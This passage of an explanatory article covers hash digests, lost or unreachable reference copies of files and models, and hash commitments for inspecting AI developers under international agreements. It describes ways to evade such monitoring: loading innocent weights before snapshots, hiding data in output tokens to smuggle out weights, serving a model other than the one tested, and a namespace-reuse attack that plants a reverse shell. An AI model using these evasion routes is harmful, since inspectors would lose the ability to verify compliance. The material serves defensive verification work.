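Black was right about accidental collisions. A silent error is worse than a detected one, but no realistic difference in harm could offset odds as low as 4 in 10^54. The objection about real data is also weak for cryptographic functions, because unusually frequent collisions among ordinary files would be a serious flaw in the function, and the enormous number of files hashed every day would probably have exposed it.

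Henson was right that hash functions have a limited life. Two years after her paper, SHA-1 had a known theoretical weakness, and Subversion was still using it as a unique identifier twelve years after that. Black's advice to choose an unbroken function works only if someone keeps checking that the function is unbroken and the store has a way to replace it.

The two were arguing about storage systems, where a server usually holds both files and can compare their bytes. A hospital or an inspector with only a 32-byte reference value cannot do this, so their only real choice is which hash function to trust.

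### Defences

The simplest defence is to keep the whole digest, since each hexadecimal character removed makes a forgery 16 times easier. A program can display a shortened version as long as it compares the complete one.

A store can also compare bytes when it receives a file whose digest is already in the index. This requires one extra read of the existing copy, and only for apparent duplicates. If the bytes differ, the store should refuse the new file and alert the operator. This check would have protected WebKit's repository. It doesn't work for systems like Xet, in which the client skips uploading chunks the server already has, because the server never receives the second set of bytes. Uploading them just for this check isn't worth the extra network traffic with SHA-256 or BLAKE3, but a store that still depends on SHA-1 and accepts files from strangers should compare the bytes until it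 can switch to a stronger hash function.

Recording the file's length with the digest adds little. Collision attacks normally produce two files of the same length, as SHAttered did.

Using two hash functions together is much weaker than it sounds. Suppose a developer records a SHA-256 digest and a digest from another 256-bit function. Joux (2004) showed in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions* that finding a collision in both takes far fewer than the roughly 2^256 trials their combined 512 bits suggest, if one of the functions processes its input in order, as SHA-256 does.

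1. The attacker finds two different blocks that lead SHA-256 to the same intermediate value, which takes about 2^128 trials.
2. Starting from that value, the attacker finds a second such pair, then a third, and continues until there are 128 pairs.
3. The attacker can now choose either block from each pair. This gives 2^128 different files, all with the same SHA-256 digest.
4. By the birthday formula, two files among so many have a good chance of sharing the other function's 256-bit digest as well.

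The total is about 128 × 2^128, or 2^135. The second digest makes the attack roughly 128 times harder, rather than the 2^128 times the developer might have expected. For the old combination of MD5 and SHA-1, the same method takes about 2^80 trials, since finding the MD5 collisions takes almost no computation. That is still about 120,000 times the work of SHAttered.

Using two hash functions is more useful as insurance. Two files must collide under each function to collide under the combination, so the combination is at least as strong as the better function. If somebody breaks SHA-256 in 2035, a SHA3-256 digest recorded alongside it in 2026 will still be good, and the owner will have time to replace SHA-256. The two functions should have different designs so that one discovery is unlikely to break both. SHA-256 and SHA-512 would be a poor pair because Li and colleagues attack reduced versions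 of both with the same method.

An inspector who takes the reference directly from a supplier's file can also guard against collisions by putting a random value in front of the file's contents and hashing the two together. The inspector chooses this value only once the supplier can no longer change the file. A colliding pair prepared in advance is computed for a particular beginning, so adding an unexpected one will almost certainly make the two files' digests differ. Adding the random value at the end would not help, because the hash function's intermediate values for the two files are already equal by then. The inspector has to store the random value with the digest and cannot compare the result with digests that others have published for the same file, so it makes sense to record an ordinary SHA-256 digest too.

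## What fails when a reference is lost or unreachable

Nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 digest, but losing a reference takes only a failed disk or a deleted account. The consequences depend on what is missing:

| What goes wrong | What a checker can still do | What a checker can no longer do | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference value is gone | Read, run and test the reference copy | Show that this copy, or any other file, is the original | Good if someone else noted the value |
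| The reference copy is gone | Recognise the original if someone supplies it | Restore it, test it or see what has changed in a file that fails to match | None, unless another copy exists |
| The service that supplies references is down | Check versions whose reference values are saved locally | Check other versions, or learn that the manufacturer has withdrawn one | Good once the service returns |
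| The signing key or certificate is no longer trustworthy | Compare files with digests noted earlier | Rely on the signature to show who vouched for a manifest | Good if the signer can confirm the old digests from other records and sign them again |
| The name now leads to other bytes | Detect the change, given a digest noted earlier | Obtain the original by asking for that name | Depends on whether the original survives elsewhere |

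### A value without a copy, or a copy without a value

Suppose a hospital approves a firmware image in 2026, records its SHA-256 digest and later loses the image. If a supplier finds an old file in 2030, the hospital can tell within seconds whether it is the approved version. Until the hospital has a matching copy, it can't reinstall the firmware, search it for a newly reported vulnerability, or find out how the firmware on a mismatched device differs from it. It also can't switch to another hash function if SHA-256 becomes unsafe, because computing a new digest, such as SHA3-256, requires the file.

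After a partial loss, a reference with separate digests for parts of the model is more useful than a single digest for the whole. If one of a model's 30 weight shards is missing, the single digest can't confirm the other 29, because it depends on all 30. A manifest can, because it has a digest for each shard. A Merkle tree does the same for blocks, but only if someone has kept the digests inside the tree as well as the root. For a 140 GB model cut into blocks of 8,192 bytes, the full tree takes up about 1.1 GB, less than 1 per cent of the model's size, so the owner can store many more copies of the tree than of the weights.

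Someone who has a copy of the model but no trusted reference hash can run the model, test it and compute its hash. But that hash only identifies the copy as it is today, and an intruder may have altered it earlier. The file's date doesn't help, because anyone who can change the file can usually change the date too. The new hash can therefore replace the lost reference only if the owner has other reasons to believe the copy is intact.

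Such grounds have to come from outside the store, for example from a digest in an old contract or a copy at another organisation. Agreement between copies is good evidence only if the copies are independent. Ten mirrors of one altered upload all have the same digest. If two institutes downloaded a model separately, kept it on unconnected systems and get the same digest, an attacker could only have altered it before either download or by making the same change in both places.

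Losing a reference hash is also easier to prevent than losing a reference copy. The hash is only 32 bytes and usually disappears because nobody thought to keep it, whereas someone may have decided that the copy was too large to duplicate.

### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's government lost a large file store in a fire in late September 2025. The fire, at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs many of the government's computer systems, disrupted 647 systems and destroyed 96, according to Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*. One of the 96 was G-Drive, where officials kept their work files. Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* reports that the government expected G-Drive to be difficult to recover because it had no backup.

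G-Drive's size, 858 terabytes, is a weak explanation for its missing backup, although an unnamed source quoted by Tom's Hardware offered it. Copying that much data over a 10-gigabit connection takes about eight days, and later backups need to include only new and changed files. Reports differ on how many people lost files. *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025) gives about 750,000 officials, while Government Technology gives 125,000 users. The larger number may include officials who had access but rarely used it.

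Nobody has suggested that G-Drive held reference hashes or AI models, but a store of model weights would be just as vulnerable. G-Drive's 858 terabytes could hold about 430 models with a trillion parameters each. Their SHA-256 digests would fit in 14 kilobytes. A copy of those digests in another city would have survived the fire, but the models could not have been recovered from it.

A list of digests would still have been useful. Tom's Hardware reported that the teams had trouble working out which data they had lost. If the average file on G-Drive was 1 megabyte, there were about 858 million files, and their digests would take 27 gigabytes. With file names added, the list would probably fit on a portable drive. Officials could have used the list to see what was missing and to confirm that a file found on a laptop or in an old email was the version from G-Drive.

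The other destroyed systems show that an owner's assurance about backups can be unreliable. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 had backups. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none of the 96 had disaster recovery for its servers, and that an official claim that over 60 per cent of systems had daily backups did not match the facts. The two reports partly describe different things, because a backup preserves the data while disaster recovery provides other machines to run the service. For a reference copy, an outsider can check the owner's assurance by asking the owner to hash the backup and comparing the result with the reference value.

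### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Publishers can deliberately take down public models. Until August 2024, the usual source for version 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion was a Hugging Face Hub repository owned by the company RunwayML. Its page, *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, had 11,200 likes. RunwayML then took the repository down, and a user, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, advised others to switch to another source in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*.

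Deleting a Hub repository removes both the public copy of the weights and their published SHA-256 digests, because the pointer files containing the digests are in the same repository. Anyone who was relying on looking up the digest when they needed it loses access to both.

People who still requested the model got a "404" error, the standard response for a missing page. One user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, thought it was a licensing problem and asked Hugging Face to reset their permissions. Someone replied that the repository no longer existed and recommended a mirror "with the same content", but gave no way to check that the content matched.

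The recommended mirror belongs to an account called stable-diffusion-v1-5. Hugging Face's page for the account lists one team member and 2.36 million downloads of the model. The mirror's description, reproduced in flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, identifies it as a mirror with no connection to RunwayML. Many people were therefore getting the model from someone other than its publisher.

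Another archive, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, makes a more specific claim, describing one of its files as "the exact original hash-identical model as uploaded by RunwayML". Anyone who has the original digest can easily test this. But the description contains no digest, and ZXC172's re-upload, also titled *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, repeats it in full. Readers can look up the archived file's digest on the Hub, but that shows only which file Comfy-Org uploaded. The copied sentence on ZXC172's page still refers to Comfy-Org's file rather than the one ZXC172 uploaded, which shows how such claims can spread.

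A careful user in 2026 would need a digest recorded before August 2024. A Git copy of the old repository would have one, and a catalogue of image models or the notes of someone who ran the model might too. If the notes contain only the ten characters shown by stable-diffusion-webui, the user could detect an accidental mix-up but not a determined forger's file. An old commit digest may be less useful than a file digest, because uploading the files again to make a mirror creates new commits even if every file is identical.

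Comfy-Org's archive also has a version converted to 16-bit numbers, with a header added, so its digest cannot match the original's. Rounding each number to 16 bits involves no search for a scale, so someone could probably repeat the conversion and get the same tensors. They would again need a copy of the original, since its digest cannot confirm a converted file.

### Deleted names that anyone can register

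After a deletion, a request for the old name may later return a different model. On the Hub, a model's full name consists of its owner's account name and a model name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that once an owner deleted an account, anyone could register that account name and upload a new model under the old full name.

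How easily users can notice the danger depends on what the owner did before deleting the account. If the owner did not transfer the model, requests for it fail, and users have a reason to investigate. If the owner transferred it to another account, the Hub redirects requests for the old name to the new one, and programs continue to work. If an attacker then registers the old account name and uploads a model there, the redirection stops and the same requests return the attacker's model, with no interruption visible to users.

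Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two commercial services that offer models from the Hub. They searched the catalogue of Google's Vertex AI for models whose owners had deleted their accounts, and found several that Google still marked as verified. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing a *reverse shell*, a program that connects to the attacker's computer and accepts commands from it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the isolated environment where it ran. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the permissions of the machine running the model. They removed the reverse shells after the tests.

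They also found thousands of open-source projects that requested models by names an attacker could register. Some models on Kaggle, Google's data-science site, had the same weakness, so the problem can affect people who never use the Hub directly.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans its catalogue every day for models whose owners have gone, then blocks their deployment. This closes most of the gap, but if the scan only looks for missing accounts, an attacker who registers a name within hours of its deletion could escape it. Saraf and Balassiano considered the general problem unsolved when they published in September 2025.

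They recommend pinning each model to a commit. If an attacker then takes over the name, the request should fail instead of returning a malicious model. A failed request is much better than a hidden substitution, but it still leaves the user without the model, so they also recommend keeping a checked copy in storage the user controls. Third, they recommend searching a project's code for model names, including the default settings, comments and documentation, because a name in an example can end up in a working program.

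### Signing keys that are no longer trustworthy

Losing a signing key is far less serious than having it stolen. If a publisher loses the only copy of a private key, old signatures remain valid, but the publisher has to distribute a new public key before signing anything else. If a thief copies the key, the thief can sign altered models with signatures that users can't distinguish from genuine ones.

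Suppose a thief copied a publisher's signing key on 1 June and the publisher noticed on 1 September. The thief can write any date into a new signature, so signatures dated before June are still good evidence only if a transparency log or another trusted record shows when they were made. A log entry from March, for example, shows that the signature existed before the theft. The publisher has to check entries from June to August against its own release records.

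Users who verified a model and recorded its digest before the theft can keep checking the model against that record. They need the publisher again only for new releases. A user's own record may not be enough for firmware, because a device with secure boot checks the signature itself and will accept firmware signed by the thief until the device is configured to reject the stolen key.

A signing identity can pass to a new owner, as an account name can. In keyless signing, a certificate may name an email address. If a start-up closes and lets its domain lapse, someone else can register the domain, receive mail at that address and perhaps obtain a new certificate for it. A user who accepts any valid signature from that address would then accept the new owner's models. Comparing the signature's date with the date the company closed would reveal the change of owner.

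### Refusing or running when the reference is unreachable

When a program can't fetch a reference, it either refuses to run the artefact (*failing closed*) or runs it unchecked (*failing open*).

If servers fail closed, they cannot start without the reference service. This is often tolerable because most machines are already running. If 1,000 servers each restart once a month at random times, a six-hour outage affects about eight of them. The danger is an outage during a mass restart. After a power cut, all 1,000 servers would need the service at once, and the machines that host the verifier might also be waiting for approval. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can also do so by blocking the service.

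Failing open avoids the downtime but makes the check almost useless against a capable attacker. Someone who has installed altered firmware can simply stop the verifier from reaching the manifests, for example by changing a network setting, instead of forging a signature or finding a collision. The check still catches accidental damage whenever the service is working.

A program must also distinguish an unreachable service from an unfavourable answer. A mismatch or an invalid signature is a reason to refuse under any policy. A missing manifest is harder to interpret, because the service may be down or the manufacturer may have no manifest for that version. The second case is suspicious, because the manufacturer may never have released that firmware. An operator can tell the two apart by requesting a manifest known to exist.

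A verifier can save reference values while the reference service is working and use them during an outage. The digest of a firmware release never changes, so an old value still detects altered firmware just as well. But the manufacturer's approval of that release can go out of date, because someone may find a vulnerability or steal the signing key. An expiry date on saved values limits how long the verifier can rely on them without learning of such a problem.

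Suppose a verifier refreshes its values every day and each is valid for seven days. Even if an outage begins just before a refresh, servers with known versions can start for at least six more days. The three policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | A 12-hour outage | An attacker blocks the service and installs altered firmware | An attacker blocks the service and installs an old release with a known flaw |
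|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No server can start | The server does not start | The server does not start |
| Run anyway | All servers can start | The altered firmware runs | The old release runs |
| Use saved values for seven days | Servers with known versions can start | The server does not start | The old release runs for seven days at most, and only if the verifier still had it as approved |

Seven days is only an example. A developer guarding secret weights might choose one day and accept more downtime, while a remote clinic with a poor connection might need a month. The operator also has to fetch the reference hashes for a new release before installing it, or an outage during an update will stop every updated machine.

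The expiry date needs to be signed along with the reference value, or an intruder can extend it. The verifier also needs a reliable clock, because anyone who can set the clock back can keep an expired approval in use indefinitely.

An inspector visiting a developer's data centre can usually fail closed, meaning they withhold a pass when the reference is unreachable, because an incomplete inspection doesn't stop anything from working. The inspector should record that the check did not take place and try again later. Otherwise, a developer who controls the building's network could pass the inspection by disconnecting the network.

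### Dependence on one hub

For public models, many of these losses could occur at one company, Hugging Face. NVIDIA reported more than 3 million models and 18 million users on the Hugging Face Hub in September 2026, when it announced an agreement to buy the company. Many users get both the model and its digest there, so an outage, deletion or break-in can affect both.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still expected to complete NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve it. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

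NVIDIA has promised to keep the Hub open. It committed to letting people upload and download the models of their choice and to supporting other companies' chips, in a filing described by International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*. These promises address the worry that NVIDIA might favour its own hardware. In its announcement, NVIDIA does not promise to preserve deleted models, keep their digests available or reserve the names of closed accounts.

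The Hub was already a single point of failure under its present owners, and it has good reasons to delete some models. In early October 2026 it removed a modified version of the model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that similar models remained and that the company did not answer questions about the difference in treatment. Even a justified removal can hinder an investigator who later finds a copy on a suspect's computer and wants to know whether it is the same model. Publishing the digests of removed models could help the investigator without distributing the weights.

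Customers already rely on NVIDIA to vouch for its GPUs. If NVIDIA also owned the Hub, a hospital that checked a downloaded model against the Hub's digest and its GPU against NVIDIA's manifests would rely on one company for both checks. But NVIDIA has far more money than Hugging Face to spend on security and reliable storage, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive blamed the July 2026 breach on engineering mistakes.

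Whoever owns the Hub cannot change a digest that someone else has already recorded. One SHA-256 digest for each of its 3 million models would take up 96 megabytes, which any university or hospital could keep on a memory stick. The model files take up many petabytes, so few organisations could replace the Hub as a source of copies.

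## Hash commitments in the verification of AI agreements

An inspector checking whether an AI developer is keeping an agreement can rarely have copies of the developer's files, because the weights and training data are trade secrets and customers' messages are private. Instead, the developer can give the inspector a digest of each file and keep the file itself. Later the inspector may demand any of the files and check whether it matches its digest. Cryptographers call a digest used in this way a *commitment*.

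The developer gives the inspector the files' digests before the inspector chooses which files to demand. Collision resistance prevents the developer from substituting a different file after seeing the request, and preimage resistance prevents the inspector from recovering a file's contents from its digest.

In this arrangement, only the developer being inspected holds copies of the reference files. If it loses one, the inspector has to decide whether the loss was an accident.

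### Snapshots of the weights during training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed hash commitments as a way for governments to check compliance with rules on large training runs, such as a limit on computation or a ban on certain data. During training, each AI chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. In the proposal, the chip's firmware pauses the work at random moments, copies those weights to the owner's storage and computes their digest. The timing is random because an owner who knew the timetable could load innocent weights just before each snapshot. The firmware keeps the digest in memory that only it can write to, or signs the digest and sends it to a server the inspector trusts.

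The inspector can learn little from a snapshot alone, because it is a fragment of an unknown model. The developer therefore also keeps a *training transcript* of the settings, the training data in order and a series of full checkpoints. The inspector first receives only digests of these. Later, the developer supplies the files inside a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspector's program confirms that the files match the digests, repeats the training between some neighbouring checkpoints, and tests whether the result comes close to the later checkpoint.

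That last test is approximate because repeating the same training on the same data gives slightly different weights. But the digest comparison is exact, so a developer who has lost a snapshot can't count on recreating it by training again.

Shavit also suggests that the firmware record a digest of the settings and data when training starts. Because the final snapshot does not exist at that point, the developer would find it hard to invent a harmless history that ends in it. This method is difficult to extend to some reinforcement learning, where the training data are generated as the model trains.

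The inspector examines a random sample of chips. If an owner has 100,000 chips and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average, Shavit calculates that inspecting 771 chips a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. This assumes that the inspector can recognise a false transcript. Researchers have fooled an earlier version of the retraining test, and Shavit leaves a reliable version as an open problem.

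### One model through training, testing and deployment

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research institute RAND, extended the subject from training to deployment. It describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

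One of their example rules would require developers to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before deploying it widely. To enforce this, an inspector has to know that the developer trained, tested and deployed the same model. The inspector can compare three digests: the digest of the last checkpoint in the training transcript, the testers' digest of the weights they tested, and the inspector's own digest of the weights that reproduce a randomly chosen answer to a customer. If all three are equal, the test results apply to the model that customers use. Without the third, the developer could submit a cautious model for testing and serve another. A developer who quantises the model before deployment would also need a verifiable record of the conversion.

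Commitments can also help whistleblowers. In one procedure from Baker and colleagues, the developer loads its declared training code onto a supervised computer, and an employee checks whether it is the code the team used. The inspector cannot see the screen, but a digest taken from the computer shows whether the employee saw the same files that the developer declared elsewhere. The employee may be able to tell whether the declaration was truthful, which a digest can't show.

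### One challenge from capture to verdict

Two designs from 2026 hash the traffic on a data centre's cables, so they could work with AI chips already in use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving the building. The paper, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, builds on earlier proposals, including a 2024 report by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes a complete verification system for rival states that includes such devices.

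1. *Capture.* The request enters a group of AI servers and the answer leaves over the same cable. A tap hashes all the traffic in groups of packets, without recognising where one request ends and the next begins.
2. *Commitment.* The tap sends the digests out through an optical splitter, a piece of fused glass fibre that gives both sides the same signal. The developer recomputes the digests from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
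3. *Storage.* Both sides store the digests. The developer also stores the traffic, or whatever it needs to regenerate the traffic exactly, and writes a manifest that states which digests belong to which request.
4. *Selection.* At any later time, the inspector picks some of the digests at random and sends them over a one-way link to a sealed auditing room in the data centre.
5. *Production.* The developer supplies the traffic behind those digests, the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the computation.
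6. *Matching.* Separate computers, each trusted by a different party, hash the traffic, compare the digests and reassemble the request and the answer.
7. *Re-execution.* Each computer has the model answer the request again and compares the result with the recorded answer. It can give the heavy work to a fast machine that it does not trust. That machine never receives the recorded answer, so it cannot simply copy it.
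8. *Verdict.* Programs test whether the model was on the approved list and whether the use was permitted. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree, and if all is well it contains little more than the challenged digests.

Re-execution needs the exact weights in the number format the developer deployed, the type of chip, the software versions, the way the model was divided among chips, and the number of requests the chips processed together. Only that number changes while the model is serving customers, so the developer has to log it continuously.

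Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a developer could hide about 0.1 bits of data in each output token if re-execution accepts approximate matches to allow for the usual rounding differences. Across 200,000 busy GPUs, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Grouping more packets under each digest means fewer digests to store but more work to repeat for each challenge. In an example from the Oxford paper, each digest covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token. The first digest covers a complete answer of 120 tokens and the first 30 tokens of the next answer. The second digest covers the remaining 40 tokens of that answer and some later traffic.

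If each digest covered too little text, the inspector could recover the text by hashing guesses until one matched. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so if each digest covered one token in a predictable wrapper, the inspector could hash them all. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could try 5.2 × 10^20 inputs in a month, enough to guess almost any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens. They recommend at least ten tokens per packet, or about 100 packets per digest.

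### What 300 random checks show

Suppose a share *p* of the traffic breaks the rules and the inspector checks *n* randomly chosen items. The chance that every check passes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If this chance is below 5 per cent for a given *p*, a clean result is good evidence that the true share is smaller. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 300 clean checks, the inspector can therefore be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the traffic broke the rules.

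The formula does not include total traffic, so 300 checks are as informative for a huge data centre as for a small one. But in Cankaya's example, 200,000 GPUs answer about 17 billion requests a day, and 1 per cent of that is 170 million. Even 10,000 clean checks would leave room for about 5 million forbidden requests. Sampling therefore works well for finding large-scale cheating but is poor at finding a single request for help with a weapon.

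The rule also assumes that no check misses a violation. If the programs miss half the violations, 300 clean checks only put an upper bound of about 2 per cent on the share of violations. A request disguised as harmless research is much harder to detect than a model missing from the approved list.

### When the developer cannot produce the file

In Cankaya's design, three results end a challenge early:

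| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The file is missing or does not match its digest | The developer has failed the challenge outright |
| Re-execution gives a different answer | An investigation, since the developer may have described the work falsely or something may have gone wrong |
| The checking computers disagree | No result leaves the room, and an investigation begins |

The first rule is harsh, but if a missing file were punished less severely than a proven violation, a cheat could delete every incriminating file and blame a disk failure. Shavit likens a developer's refusal to cooperate to a company's refusal of a financial audit, where the refusal itself suggests guilt. From outside, a developer who has honestly lost the file looks the same as one who refuses to cooperate.

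Random checks find lost files as efficiently as they find forbidden ones. The table assumes an honest developer who has lost one stored item in 10,000:

| Random checks | Bound on bad traffic if all pass | Chance that the honest developer fails at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 300 | 0.99 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.30 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.10 per cent | 26 per cent |
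| 10,000 | 0.03 per cent | 63 per cent |

At 300 checks a day, a developer that had lost one in 10,000 files would fail about eleven challenges a year. Keeping losses that low would take some care. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year's outgoing traffic from 100,000 GPUs could fill 1,260 petabytes. They would store it on 28-terabyte disks costing about €22.5 million, which buys 45,000 disks, enough for one copy. If 1 per cent of the disks failed and the developer had no second copy, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one missing file.

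Losing a request affects only the one or two digests that cover it, but a developer that loses the weights of a model that answered a billion requests can no longer re-execute any of them. If the traffic was encrypted when the tap hashed it, the developer has to keep the key as well as the text, because the text alone has a different digest. A fire like the one in Daejeon could leave a developer unable to answer any challenge.

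### Telling accidents from concealment

A failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a mistake in the checking software, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. The threat of detection no longer deters cheating if a cheat can always blame a malfunction, but false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the inspector treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

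Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand, so that both sides know the typical false alarms, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of error or malice. The draft does not specify what these investigations would involve, and they are the hardest part to negotiate.

Baker and colleagues give a more detailed list of responses. The inspector can first ask for an explanation, then check the suspicious area more heavily, then demand more information than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, the inspector could require the developer to switch off some of its computers during the investigation. The other parties could also impose a partial penalty for ambiguous findings, so that nobody gains by accumulating them.

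Heavier checking should work well for lost files. A broken disk loses everything stored on it, so the missing files should all come from one device and have nothing else in common. If they come from several disks but all belong to the same customer or the same week, an accident is much less plausible.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest screening for suspicious rates of hardware failure. From Meta's experience of training Llama 3, they estimate that 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. The inspector can't recover a lost file by repeating the computation, but can use repetition to check for errors during re-execution, because the same random error is very unlikely to occur twice. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 temporary memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation.

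For rules that limit a share of the traffic, an agreement could count every missing file as a violation, so that inspectors need not judge why it is missing. One failure in 300 checks raises the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the violation rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, and the inspector would need about 474 checks with a single failure to bring it back to 1 per cent. A cheating developer gains nothing by deleting a forbidden file, and an honest developer with few losses stays below the limit. This approach doesn't work where one violation is too many, as with a secret training run, because the missing checkpoint could be the only evidence of the run.

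A developer can report lost files before the inspector selects any to check. Reporting early shows that the developer did not delete a file because the inspector selected it, but a dishonest developer could declare incriminating files lost in advance. The agreement would therefore need to limit declared losses, and the inspector should compare them with the manifest to look for suspicious patterns.

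### The storage a developer would need

Shavit notes that each checkpoint may take up terabytes and that the developer has to keep it until the inspector has checked it. Total storage depends mainly on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. The estimate below assumes a trillion-parameter model trained for 90 days on 100,000 chips. Each checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes in total, which covers the weights and the extra numbers the training program needs to continue. Disks cost €500 per 28 terabytes, as in the Oxford paper. The last column shows how long a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need to repeat the training between two checkpoints.

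| One checkpoint every | Checkpoints | Storage for one copy | Cost of disks | Time to repeat one interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90 | 1.3 petabytes | €22,500 | 100 days |
| Hour | 2,160 | 30 petabytes | €540,000 | about 4 days |
| Six minutes | 21,600 | 302 petabytes | €5.4 million | 10 hours |

Frequent checkpoints require more storage from the developer but less computing from the inspector. At two dollars per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use, the training would cost about $430 million. Disks for hourly checkpoints would add roughly 0.1% to that for each copy, not counting servers, electricity and staff.

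If each chip saved one of Shavit's snapshots every ten days, the run would produce 900,000 of them. If each contained 20 gigabytes of weights, they would fill another 18 petabytes.

The cost also depends on how long the developer has to keep the files. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to recheck old records with better software, so that a cheat has to worry about future methods as well as present ones. Baker and colleagues suggest storing sensitive customer data for perhaps only days, especially if the inspector has found no discrepancies. They estimate that storing such data for a month costs about 0.01 per cent as much as processing it, so the case for a short period rests on privacy, though it also gives files less time to go missing.

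They also suggest that the inspector choose a random sample of digests early, so that the developer has to keep only the files behind those digests. This would save most of the storage. But a developer who learns which requests are in the sample while still processing them might treat those requests differently.

### What exists so far

These are all proposals, and none of the papers reports a working system. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the chip features and external devices until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

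The hashing device in the Oxford paper exists as a design and a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Specialised hardware should close that gap, since other researchers have built a device that removes hidden signals from traffic at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

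Several parts of the MIRI design closely resemble existing commercial systems. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to tap, timestamp and record its network traffic. For re-execution, Cankaya has written a proof-of-concept program that exactly reproduces a chip's rounding for a model with 4 billion parameters, but it is not yet efficient. The engineering company Amodo Design is studying whether optical splitters work reliably on the fastest cables inside data centres. Engineers still need to test the combination of taps, auditing room and mutual checks, and independent specialists still need to try to defeat it.

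## Keeping references usable: copies, repair and new hashes

A developer that has given digests to an inspector must be able to produce the files they were computed from for as long as the inspector may ask. A hospital needs the firmware image it approved for as long as it runs the device. Both need separate plans for their reference values, which they can publish widely, and their reference copies, which they have to pay for and guard.

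### Transparency logs

A reference hash is harder to change when it appears in more places. Starting in 1995, Surety, a company that certified the dates of documents, published a hash every week in the classified notices of the New York Times that covered its customers' documents. To backdate a document, someone would have had to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

A *transparency log* does the same job online and is easier to search. It is a public list that an operator can add entries to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without leaving evidence. An entry for a model might hold its name, version, digest and signature. The operator builds a Merkle tree over all the entries and regularly signs and publishes the tree's root.

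Suppose a log has four entries, with digests h1 to h4 and the root R4 = H(h12 ‖ h34). An outsider saves R4. The operator then adds two more entries:

- h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6)
- R6 = H(R4 ‖ h56)

The operator publishes R6 and h56. The outsider hashes the saved R4 together with h56, and the result equals R6 if the first four entries are unchanged. If the operator had altered or deleted entry 2, the left half of the new tree would have a different digest. Hashing the saved R4 with any h56 would then not produce the new root, unless the operator could find a collision in H.

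A user who looks up one entry needs only the digests on its path to the root. In a log with an entry for each of the 3 million models on the Hugging Face Hub, that is 22 digests, or 704 bytes.

Nobody can remove an entry from the log without being noticed, so a publisher who regrets a release adds a new entry that marks the release as withdrawn. The old digest stays in the log.

An operator could cheat by keeping two logs, a true one for the public and an altered one for a chosen victim, and each would pass the test above. The victim can discover this by comparing signed roots with other people's. Two different signed roots for a log of the same length prove that the operator cheated. Some logs therefore have independent witnesses who sign each root, and users' software rejects any root without their signatures.

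A log can also contain false entries, because someone who steals a publisher's signing key can log an altered model and the entry will look genuine. The publisher will notice only if it watches the log for entries in its own name.

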